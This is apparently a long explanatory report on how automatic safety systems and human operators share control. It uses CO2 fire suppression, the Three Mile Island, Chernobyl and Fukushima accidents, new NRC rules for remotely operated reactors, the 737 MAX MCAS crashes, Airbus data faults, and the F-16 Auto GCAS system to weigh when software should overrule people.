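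A **time delay** before the gas is released lets people leave, but the fire keeps growing. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output rises with the square of time. If so, a fire detected after one minute doubles in output during a 25-second delay and nearly quadruples during the full 55 seconds designed for Building 648. Such a delay would be too long in some aluminium rolling mills, where gas starts flowing from nozzles close to the machinery in under five seconds. The EPA describes an insurer's compromise for rooms that are usually empty, in which the delay operates only when people are inside.

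An **abort switch** lets someone halt the countdown, typically by holding down a button. This prevents a discharge after a false alarm, but if someone mistakes a real fire for a false alarm, the delay gives the fire more time to spread. The switch is only useful if there is a warning and the release circuit responds to the switch. A button connected through the Idaho panel might have been useless, because the false signals bypassed the panel's normal logic.

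A **physical lockout valve** closes the pipe between the cylinders and the room, so gas cannot reach the room, whatever signal the controller sends. A software setting can tell the controller not to release gas, but a faulty controller may release it anyway. After the Idaho accident, the panel's manufacturer told investigators, "Software disable is not lock-out," according to the Department of Energy report. Removing the control heads would also have prevented the accident, but the investigators preferred a valve because it blocks every way of starting a discharge.

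The room has no gas protection while the valve is shut, or afterwards if somebody forgets to reopen it. Owners can post a fire watch and connect a position sensor that warns when the valve is closed. Valves can also fail to protect people. Two people died during a test aboard the cargo ship Cape Diamond because the main discharge valve was not fully closed and nobody had cleared the engine room.

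Adding an **odorant** to carbon dioxide reduces fire protection very little. The gas has no colour or smell at low concentrations and sinks into pits and tunnels, so an added scent can warn people who would otherwise walk into it. In Japan in 1993, people entered an outdoor pit without knowing that a training exercise had filled it with gas. The smell is little help to someone standing under the nozzles, who may have only seconds to get out.

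Less toxic gases reduce the harm if every other measure fails. Nitrogen is one option, but putting out an ethanol fire takes about 1.8 times as much nitrogen as carbon dioxide by volume, so owners need more storage space. It leaves about 11% oxygen in the air, which most healthy people can tolerate for a few minutes. Halon-type gases need less space, but they can also kill if the dose is too high or the tanks contain the wrong gas, as the deaths on the Nerpa show.

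### What the rules require

US workplace rules allow carbon dioxide systems in occupied rooms. If the design concentration is above 4%, as it is for practically every such system, an alarm must sound before discharge, early enough for people to leave. Many local authorities also enforce NFPA 12, the US fire-code body's standard for these systems. At the time of the Idaho accident, NFPA 12 required a lockout when people unfamiliar with the system were in the protected space, but did not say how to achieve one.

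Cates and Austin (2022) note in *The 1998 TRA 648 Carbon Dioxide Fatality* that the standard has changed many times since. Current editions restrict new room-flooding carbon dioxide systems in normally occupied spaces. They also call for lockout valves and for alarms and delays driven by gas pressure, which can work even if the electronics fail. At the Idaho site, the fire department now receives a briefing before all high-hazard work and decides whether to stand by.

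International shipping rules generally prohibit the automatic release of gas into a whole compartment, so a crew member has to order it. The US Coast Guard requires two separate controls and a delay of at least 20 seconds for passenger-ship systems with more than 300 pounds of carbon dioxide. Since 2013 it has also required lockout valves and odorants on certain new systems aboard commercial vessels.

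Letting the crew decide when to release the gas gives them time to check that everyone is out, but they can miscount. *US Coast Guard Safety Alert 07/17* (2017), circulated by the marine contractors' association IMCA, describes engineers who thought they had accounted for everyone in an engine room but had missed a Coast Guard inspector who was still inside.

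## Operators and automatic protection at three nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, and an hour later it still gives off a little over 1% of the heat the reactor produces at full power. In a reactor the size of Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1, this is roughly 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces or recondenses that water, the fuel melts. Automatic protection therefore has to stop the reaction and then keep the core cool, and operators can help or hinder with both. People who want to keep operators away from the safety systems can cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but it is much harder to make that case from Fukushima.

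### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Rising pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve's opening mechanism no longer had power, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut.

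About two minutes later, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which began forcing water into the circuit, the right response to a leak. The operators cut the flow back within a few minutes because they thought the circuit had too much water. No instrument showed the water level in the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was high. But steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the reading rose as the circuit emptied. The operators had also been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure.

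The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that about 2,650 litres a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and at least 380 through a drain line, while one pump put back about 190. The leak slowed as the pressure dropped, but the circuit lost some 120,000 litres in the first 100 minutes, over a third of its capacity. The stuck valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until a recently arrived supervisor had someone close a backup valve on the same line. By then much of the core could not be saved. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

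Staff had also made a mistake before the accident began. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six human, design and mechanical failures. The first is that closed valves had put both backup feedwater lines out of service.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The staff of Chernobyl unit 4 planned to use a scheduled shutdown to test whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Shortly after midnight on 26 April 1986, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. Soviet officials later blamed an operator, but a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International rejects that explanation and mentions informal reports of an equipment failure.

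The test called for about 30% power. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was now suppressing the reaction, so the operators withdrew most of the control rods to get even 200 megawatts of heat, about 6% power. They also disabled two trips, the signals that shut a reactor down automatically. One responded to the water level in the steam drums, but another drum-level trip remained active and gave adequate protection at such low power. The other disabled trip would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped, which would have prevented the operators from repeating the test if the first attempt failed.

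The test began at 01:23:04, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite sections below the parts that absorb neutrons. As the rods moved in from the top, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there sped up. As more water boiled, the reaction sped up further, and within seconds the power surge destroyed the reactor.

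Investigators at first regarded disabling the turbine trip as the fatal error. Nuclear Engineering International concludes that this probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds, because the trip would have inserted the same rods into the same core. An article from World Construction Network also argues that an automatic trip could have set off the explosion just as the button did, and adds that the monitoring system had raised no alarms.

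The operators committed a more damaging breach by withdrawing too many rods. The plant's rules set a minimum amount of absorbing material that had to stay in the core, but no interlock enforced it and no instrument continuously displayed the amount. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blamed the accident entirely on design faults. He had reason to, since he was the senior officer on duty that night and had spent four years in prison for the accident. He was largely right about the trips, but "entirely" seems too strong when his staff had pulled out rods that the rules required them to leave in. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, revised its 1986 account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) because of new information about the reactor, but stood by its general conclusions on the causes.

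### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, each a set of tubes running through a tank of water high in the reactor building. Steam rose from the reactor into the tubes, condensed and ran back down by gravity. The condensers needed no pump, so they could cool the reactor during a complete power cut as long as the valves on their pipes were open.

Those valves were there in case a pipe broke. The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, the sealed structure that holds radioactive material in. A break outside it would have drained the reactor and released radioactive steam into the building. If sensors measured flow in the pipes far above normal, an interlock treated this as a break and closed the valves on both sides of the containment wall.

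The interlock's circuit ran on batteries. If they failed, the circuit could no longer detect a broken pipe, so its designers made it close the valves whenever it lost power. This protected the plant if a pipe broke while a fuse was blown. It also meant that a total loss of power, the emergency in which the condensers mattered most, could shut them off.

The IAEA timeline of 11 March 2011 gives the first four times below. The later ones are from Japanese inquiries.

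| Time | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake strikes, and the reactor shuts down | Automatic |
| 14:47 | Alarms indicate a broken main steam pipe, although none has broken | Loss of outside power |
| 14:48 | The main steam valves close | Loss of outside power |
| 14:52 | Both isolation condensers start | Automatic |
| About 15:03 | Both condensers stop | Operators |
| 15:17 to 15:34 | One condenser runs on and off | Operators |
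| About 15:37 | The tsunami knocks out the emergency diesel generators and the batteries, and the condenser valves move towards closed | Automatic |
| 18:18 | Two valves reopen | Operators |
| 18:25 | One of the two closes again | Operators |

The false alarm at 14:47 was a smaller version of what happened to the condensers 50 minutes later. The operators stopped the condensers at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55 °C an hour that their procedures allowed. They then controlled the temperature by opening and closing one valve, which was shut when the tsunami arrived.

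How far the other valves closed depended on which power supply failed first. The pipe that returned water to the reactor had a battery-powered valve outside the containment and a valve inside that ran on alternating current, according to engineers in the forum thread *Japan Earthquake*. If the batteries failed first, the inner valve had time to move before it lost power too. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the design "fail-dangerous" in these conditions.

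The flood also left the control room dark. The lamps showing the valves' positions and the gauge for the reactor's water level were off. The shift supervisors were responsible for decisions about the reactor, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, but they could not tell whether it was being cooled. None of the operators had ever seen a condenser running. Workers sent to check the tank turned back at the reactor building because of radiation.

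When some battery power returned at 18:18, the lamps showed two of the valves shut. The operators opened them and saw steam outside the building, which suggested that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed one valve again. They could not see the position of the inner valves or reach them inside the containment. The site's emergency managers still believed that the condenser was running. It may already have been too late by 18:18, since in later simulations by the plant's owner, TEPCO, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by about 18:10.

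### Would locked controls have prevented the accidents?

Locking the operators out of the emergency pump controls at Three Mile Island would probably have kept the core under water and made the stuck valve a minor problem. The operators were wrong to cut the flow, but emergency pumps sometimes start when there is no leak, and then somebody has to stop them before they overfill the circuit. A permanent lock would also have had to leave the backup valve under manual control, because someone finally ended the leak by closing it. A 30-minute lock is easier to defend, though the operators took more than two hours to work out what was wrong and might have cut the flow as soon as the lock expired.

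Whether limiting the operators' control would have prevented the Chernobyl explosion depends on which protections were locked. If the operators had been unable to disable the trips, the explosion would have happened some seconds earlier. An interlock that kept enough rods in the core would probably have prevented it by stopping the operators from putting the reactor in such a dangerous state. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation to the 1986 review meeting in Vienna, faulted the designers for not foreseeing that staff might switch protections off and break the rules. That is a fair argument for hardening, but only if the automatic action is itself safe. At Chernobyl, the rods could speed up the reaction as they entered the core, and keeping people out would not have corrected that flaw.

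At Fukushima the interlock closed the valves when the plant needed them open, and the operators could not reverse it in time, so this was a missed stop. A separate battery for the lamps and a way to open the inner valves from outside would have helped by giving the operators better access. However, the operators had themselves turned off two condensers that had started correctly. If they had left both running, the valves would have been open when the wave came. The interlock would still have started to close them, and nobody can say how far they would have closed before the power failed.

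These accidents are also a poor sample for judging how often operators do more harm than good. When an operator notices and corrects a faulty signal, the plant usually keeps running and few outsiders hear about it.

### Grace periods and passive cooling

One response to Three Mile Island was to give operators more time. A **grace period** is the time after a fault during which the plant stays safe without any action by operators. German plants have long automated whatever is needed in the first 30 minutes. Westinghouse's AP1000, a large modern reactor, is meant to cool itself for 72 hours with no operator action and no mains or diesel power.

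A grace period removes the need to act quickly, but operators can still act. At Three Mile Island, they intervened within five minutes, although they only needed to wait. Better instruments address unnecessary intervention more directly. US rules for new reactors now require direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, and automatic indication when staff have bypassed a safety system, according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

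The long grace periods depend on **passive cooling**, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of warm fluid. The isolation condenser at Fukushima also cooled passively, but it failed because its valves closed when they lost control power. In the AP1000, the main valves that start passive cooling instead open if they lose air pressure or control power, which causes some unnecessary cooling whenever a control circuit fails.

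### Breaking the licence in an emergency

A nuclear plant's licence sets detailed limits on what operators may do, and section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations bars anyone without an operator's licence from using the controls. But no set of limits covers every accident. Since 1983, paragraph (x) of that section has allowed a plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must report it to the NRC within an hour.

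This rule is a legal form of emergency access. It lets someone on shift decide without first telephoning a regulator while the core heats up. That person may be wrong about the state of the plant, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. Permission is also of little use without working equipment. If a US crew in the position of Fukushima's had known what the tsunami would do, they could have used the rule to keep the condensers running above the permitted cooling rate. An hour later, they could not have moved the valves even with legal permission.

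The newest US regulations repeat the rule for advanced reactors. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also lets a new and more lightly regulated class of operator approve departures from the licence. It lists only people as approvers, so a program running the plant could not authorise its own departure.

### Small reactors with nobody at the controls

Companies developing small reactors want to run them remotely, or largely without operators, because a full control-room crew costs too much for a plant that powers a mine or a data centre. The United States now has one set of rules that could allow this and has proposed another.

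The first, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It divides plants by whether their safety relies on people. To count as "self-reliant", a plant must pass five tests in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Its safety analysis must meet the limits without human action, and its defence in depth (the layers of protection that back one another up) must not need an important human action. The hardest test may be that no credible human error can disable the features that keep the plant safe. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would have failed that test because an operator could turn them down.

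Industry commenters asked for a time limit, so that a plant would qualify if it could stay safe without human action for 72 hours or seven days. NRC (2026) rejected this in its reply to public comments. The plant must reach a defined safe end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. The agency also declined to add "digital software/controls" to its examples of acceptable protection against human error, saying it wanted highly robust mechanisms such as inherent design features. But the same document says applicants may meet the criteria through automation. The NRC therefore does not rule out software alone, though a developer who relies on it will presumably have more to prove than one who relies on inherent design features.

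A self-reliant plant still needs operators, though they may work off site. They must continually monitor every fuelled reactor, receive its operating data and be able to send staff to it promptly. The NRC approves their training programme but doesn't license them individually or require medical examinations, which it estimates saves about $2 million per facility. When one commenter asked for the same medical standards as for other reactor operators, the NRC replied that these operators have no role in fulfilling safety functions.

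The operators can still stop the reactor. The draft rule required a shutdown control at the operator's location only for self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators of the other class could be off site too, and the NRC extended the requirement to both. Every Part 53 plant must now let licensed operators start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. At a plant that cools itself, a wrongful stop does little harm beyond lost electricity, so there is little downside to providing this override. That paragraph of the rule does not require the command to travel separately from the plant's controller or its ordinary data link. Without such separation, the override would not be independent, and the link would also give an intruder a target.

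Part 53 allows more automatic control of the reactor's output. A plant may follow changes in demand automatically, without a person approving each change in power, if a protection system, an automatic controller or an operator can reject unsafe demands.

The second set of rules, Part 57, is for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would permit off-site or autonomous operation. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a briefing to the NRC's advisory committee, describes the entry conditions. Each reactor could hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Design-basis accidents, which a plant must be built to withstand, could expose a person outside the site to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation. The reactor would need passive cooling and a means of rapid shutdown, and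 any rise in power would have to slow the reaction, whereas at Chernobyl it sped the reaction up. If the plant could stay under the dose limit without operator action, the lighter class of licence would be enough. Otherwise, the NRC would license each operator individually, and operators would have to undergo a medical examination and pass a licensing examination approved by the agency.

One licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors under the proposal, according to Power Magazine. That may work well for faults that affect one reactor at a time. But a storm or a failed communications network could affect ten at once, and the operator would then face ten sets of alarms, or none if the link were down. The reactors would have to be safe without the operator, which the dose test is supposed to establish.

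The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* welcomes the attempt to match regulation to smaller risks, but warns that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether it succeeds. A group of states argues, in comments filed by the California Attorney General, that the technologies are untested and that the NRC should apply stricter standards until it knows more about them. The states have a point about the lack of experience, since no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC released the draft in April 2026, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*. The case for leaving out the operator therefore rests on analysis and on tests of other reactors.

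Part 57 was apparently still a proposal six months later. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the first major reactor rule the NRC had finalised under the executive order behind Part 57 was a different one, on using test data from government demonstration reactors.

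## Flight software that overrules pilots

Operators who no longer trust a reactor's automatic systems can usually shut the reactor down, but pilots have to keep flying, often with only seconds to decide. On many airliners, the software can refuse or counteract their control inputs. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots tried and failed to overcome software that was acting on a false reading. The best evidence for letting software overrule pilots comes from fighter jets, where it has repeatedly taken control from pilots who were about to hit the ground.

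### Hard limits and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, they stall, losing much of their lift. If a pilot pulls too hard out of a dive, the wings may break. **Flight envelope protection** is software that compares a pilot's commands with the limits of the envelope and is designed to keep the aircraft inside them.

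Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed no matter how far they move the stick. An A320 with its protections working will not bank past 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Past 35 degrees of bank, its control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who applies more force can still bank more steeply.

Hard limits help most when a pilot suddenly sees a hillside ahead. He can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall, and the computer keeps the wings near maximum lift. The usual argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a long dive at about 5 g, twice what an A320 would allow. The wings bent, but nobody died. But a hard limit might also have kept the aircraft out of that dive.

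Both kinds of limit depend on accurate measurements. The important one here is the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Small vanes on the sides of the nose measure it. If a vane gives a wrong reading, a pilot can push through a soft limit, but to get past a hard limit the pilot has to switch off some of the units that supply the data, which takes time and a correct diagnosis.

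### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, according to the FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down and made the column feel heavier.

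MCAS enforced no boundary, so it was not envelope protection in the strict sense. Pilots could interrupt it at any moment with the thumb switches on the control wheel, which moved the stabilizer electrically, so on paper it restricted them less than a soft limit would.

In practice, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. It took its angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Each command moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, regardless of how far it had already moved. A pilot's correction with the thumb switch reset the system, and five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor reading was still high.

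If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree nose-down command, each round leaves the stabilizer half a degree further nose-down. After five rounds it is 2.5 degrees out, the same as after one command that nobody countered. Pilots can also pull on the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged flap on the stabilizer's rear edge. But a badly tilted stabilizer overpowers the elevator.

The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018. The day before, mechanics had fitted a sensor that an earlier repair had left 21 degrees out of alignment, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the crew regained control with help from a third pilot travelling with them. They used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and flew on to Jakarta. The crew of flight 610, the flight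 after that, did not regain control, and all 189 people on board died.

FAA reviewers took the Bali flight as a sign that an average crew with no knowledge of the fault could diagnose and handle it. One flight with an extra pilot is weak evidence for that, especially since the next crew failed. Neither the aircraft's manual nor the airline's training had mentioned MCAS. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators named.

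### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved by itself. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. This time the left vane had probably broken off. Tests by the sensor's manufacturer indicated that something had hit it, most likely a bird, according to BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page of comments from the French investigators who helped with the inquiry.

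The times below are in UTC and come from the Ethiopian EAIB's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Some descriptions of the pilots' actions come from the BEA. On the stabilizer scale, 4 units is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading starts to go wrong. It reaches 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeds 15.3 |
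| About 05:40 | The flaps retract, and MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trims back for two seconds |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again. The captain trims for nine seconds, and the crew disconnect the motor with the stabilizer at 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabilizer stays put |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts a fourth time and moves the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1 |
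| 05:43:44 | The recordings end |

The cut-out switches worked, as the third command shows. But MCAS and the pilots' thumb switches moved the stabilizer through the same motor, so disconnecting it also took away the pilots' quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this left them only a hand-operated wheel. At high speed, air pressing on the stabilizer makes that wheel very hard to turn. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying at 360 to 375 knots, above its limit of 340.

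When the crew disconnected the motor, the captain was pulling on the column with a force of 80 pounds. Nearly three minutes later the fourth command moved the stabilizer, so the motor must have had power again, presumably because the crew had reconnected it to get their electric trim back. After the stabilizer moved, even a pull of 110 pounds did not raise the nose.

The broken vane that gave MCAS false readings also overloaded the pilots who were supposed to correct MCAS. It set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. Both pilots' screens showed warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings didn't match, but the BEA thinks the pilots most probably never noticed them. The first officer had flown 300 hours in total.

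The investigators disagreed about how much the crew was to blame. The Ethiopian report names only MCAS as the probable cause. The BEA agrees that MCAS played a part, but argues that the pilots also contributed by skipping the stall and airspeed checklists, repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot, trimming too little and never reducing thrust. It adds that the airline sent pilots its information about MCAS through a document system that could not show whether they had read or understood it.

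The BEA's point about thrust is strong, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But even if every criticism is right, the original design wasn't justified, because Boeing's safety case depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly to a failure that took away much of their ability to do so.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Boeing's new software places three limits on MCAS.

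| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Relied on one | Compares two, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after each use of the pilots' trim switches | Acts once per high-angle event, and again only after the angle has dropped |
| Authority | Added a further movement each time, wherever the stabilizer was | Stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |

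Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have kept MCAS from activating in both accidents. The sensors differed by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, and one of the Lion Air sensors was off by 21 degrees. When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to stop using both. The pilots then lose the heavier control feel that MCAS provides, which matters only in parts of the flight envelope that airliners rarely enter.

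Two sensors can also be wrong in the same way, for example if ice jams both vanes at the same angle, and comparing them would not catch that. The two later limits don't depend on the comparison, so MCAS could still act only once, by no more than 2.5 degrees in total, and pilots could still counter it with the column.

Boeing also added a cross-check between the two flight control computers and repaired an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree. That alert had worked only on aircraft whose owners had chosen an optional gauge. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had earlier rejected adding a light to show when MCAS was active. Pilots still have the cut-out switches. The FAA had the force needed to turn the hand wheel tested and found it acceptable up to the maximum operating speed, which flight 302 had exceeded.

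A crash at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 had already shown that a pilot's force on the control column should override the autopilot. The pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the column as a disturbance and cancelled it with a stronger command to climb, so the pilot pushed harder. The aircraft crashed. The software was carrying out an order the pilot had given by mistake, and none of its data was faulty.

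### Wrong data on two Airbuses

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. Two minutes earlier, one of the three units supplying air data to the flight control computers had begun sending brief false values. The computers responded to false values for the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

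The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, FlightGlobal reported. *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72* gives a peak vertical acceleration of −0.80 g, so loose people and objects accelerated towards the ceiling almost as fast as they would normally fall to the floor. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast.

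The ATSB noted in an interim report that the other two data units worked correctly throughout. With three sources, a computer should be able to reject a bad one, and these computers normally did. When they detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live data. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, they failed to filter it out. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours.

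Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from one unit cannot affect it. A better way for pilots to override the software would have done little for the passengers, because the first dive command ended before a pilot could have diagnosed it. Only safeguards already in the software, or fastened seat belts, could have protected them.

The more recent Airbus case is milder, though it affected far more aircraft. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when the A320's nose dropped and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board counted minor injuries to 18 passengers and four cabin crew, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Early news reports wrongly said nobody was hurt. The upset lasted four or five seconds, and the autopilot apparently stayed on and corrected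 it, according to a French notice cited in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. One automatic system therefore corrected another's error, probably faster than a pilot could have.

Airbus traced the problem to software version L104 in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons (the surfaces that raise the nose and roll the aircraft). AeroInside reported that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running that version. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace the software, and European and US regulators made the change mandatory the same day. For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version. In the same mailing-list thread, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor was astonished that engineers had got the design right and then got it wrong when they developed it further.

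About 6,000 aircraft might have had the flaw. Most needed only a quick update from the cockpit, but around 1,000 older ones needed new hardware, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still required work. Unlike a pilot's error, a software flaw affects every aircraft that carries the software, but engineers can also correct it across a whole fleet in days.

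The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause yet. In its preliminary report of January 2026, which the blog adamreport (2026) reproduces, the agency called the software's design a "possible contributing factor" and attributed that assessment to Airbus. It had sent parts of the aircraft to their manufacturers for testing.

### Software that saves pilots from the ground

Pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory. They can happen when a fighter pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates on a target for too long.

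The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020, to Lockheed's 12 F-16s. The totals presumably differ because they stop at different dates and cover different aircraft.

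One of those pilots was a foreign trainee in Arizona who lost consciousness in an F-16. No warning or cockpit procedure could have helped him, because he could not respond. He later met the test team at Edwards Air Force Base, as Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, so its estimate warrants some caution. The saves are more convincing because investigators can replay each flight and see how close the plane came to the ground.

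The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, specifies that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. A system that pulled up earlier would prevent a few more crashes, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and some of them would switch it off and lose its protection.

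The pilot can override a pull-up, as Defence Blog confirms. In most cases this reduces safety only slightly, because a pilot alert enough to use the override can usually see the ground too. A disoriented pilot is the exception, since he may be awake and confident but wrong to override the pull-up.

Like the original MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the controls without the pilot's approval. It does so once, for a few seconds, when the pilot would otherwise almost certainly die, whereas MCAS did so repeatedly to make the control column feel right. Auto GCAS also treats a pilot's failure to respond as a sign that he is incapacitated, as the emergency code on a cockpit door does, but an alert pilot who responds by pulling up makes the same correction the software would have made.

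### When there is too little time for a person

Inagaki makes the general case with a decision that every airline pilot trains for, which is whether to stop if an engine fails during the take-off run. Below a certain speed, called V1, the aircraft can still stop on the runway, and the rule is to stop. From V1 onwards, the rule is to take off and return for an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway's length and the conditions that day.

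The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. A pilot who cannot tell whether the alert is genuine may hesitate.

Inagaki built a probability model from these assumptions and compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does. Neither should always have the final say:

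- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10% of alerts are false, a needless stop causes a loss of *c*, and stopping too late adds a loss of *L*. A computer that stops at every alert has an expected loss of 0.1*c* per alert. A pilot who recognises four out of five false alerts stops needlessly on only 2% of alerts, but suppose he also hesitates and stops late on 5% of all alerts. His expected loss is 0.02*c* + 0.05*L*, so the computer does better whenever *L* is more than 1.6 times *c*.

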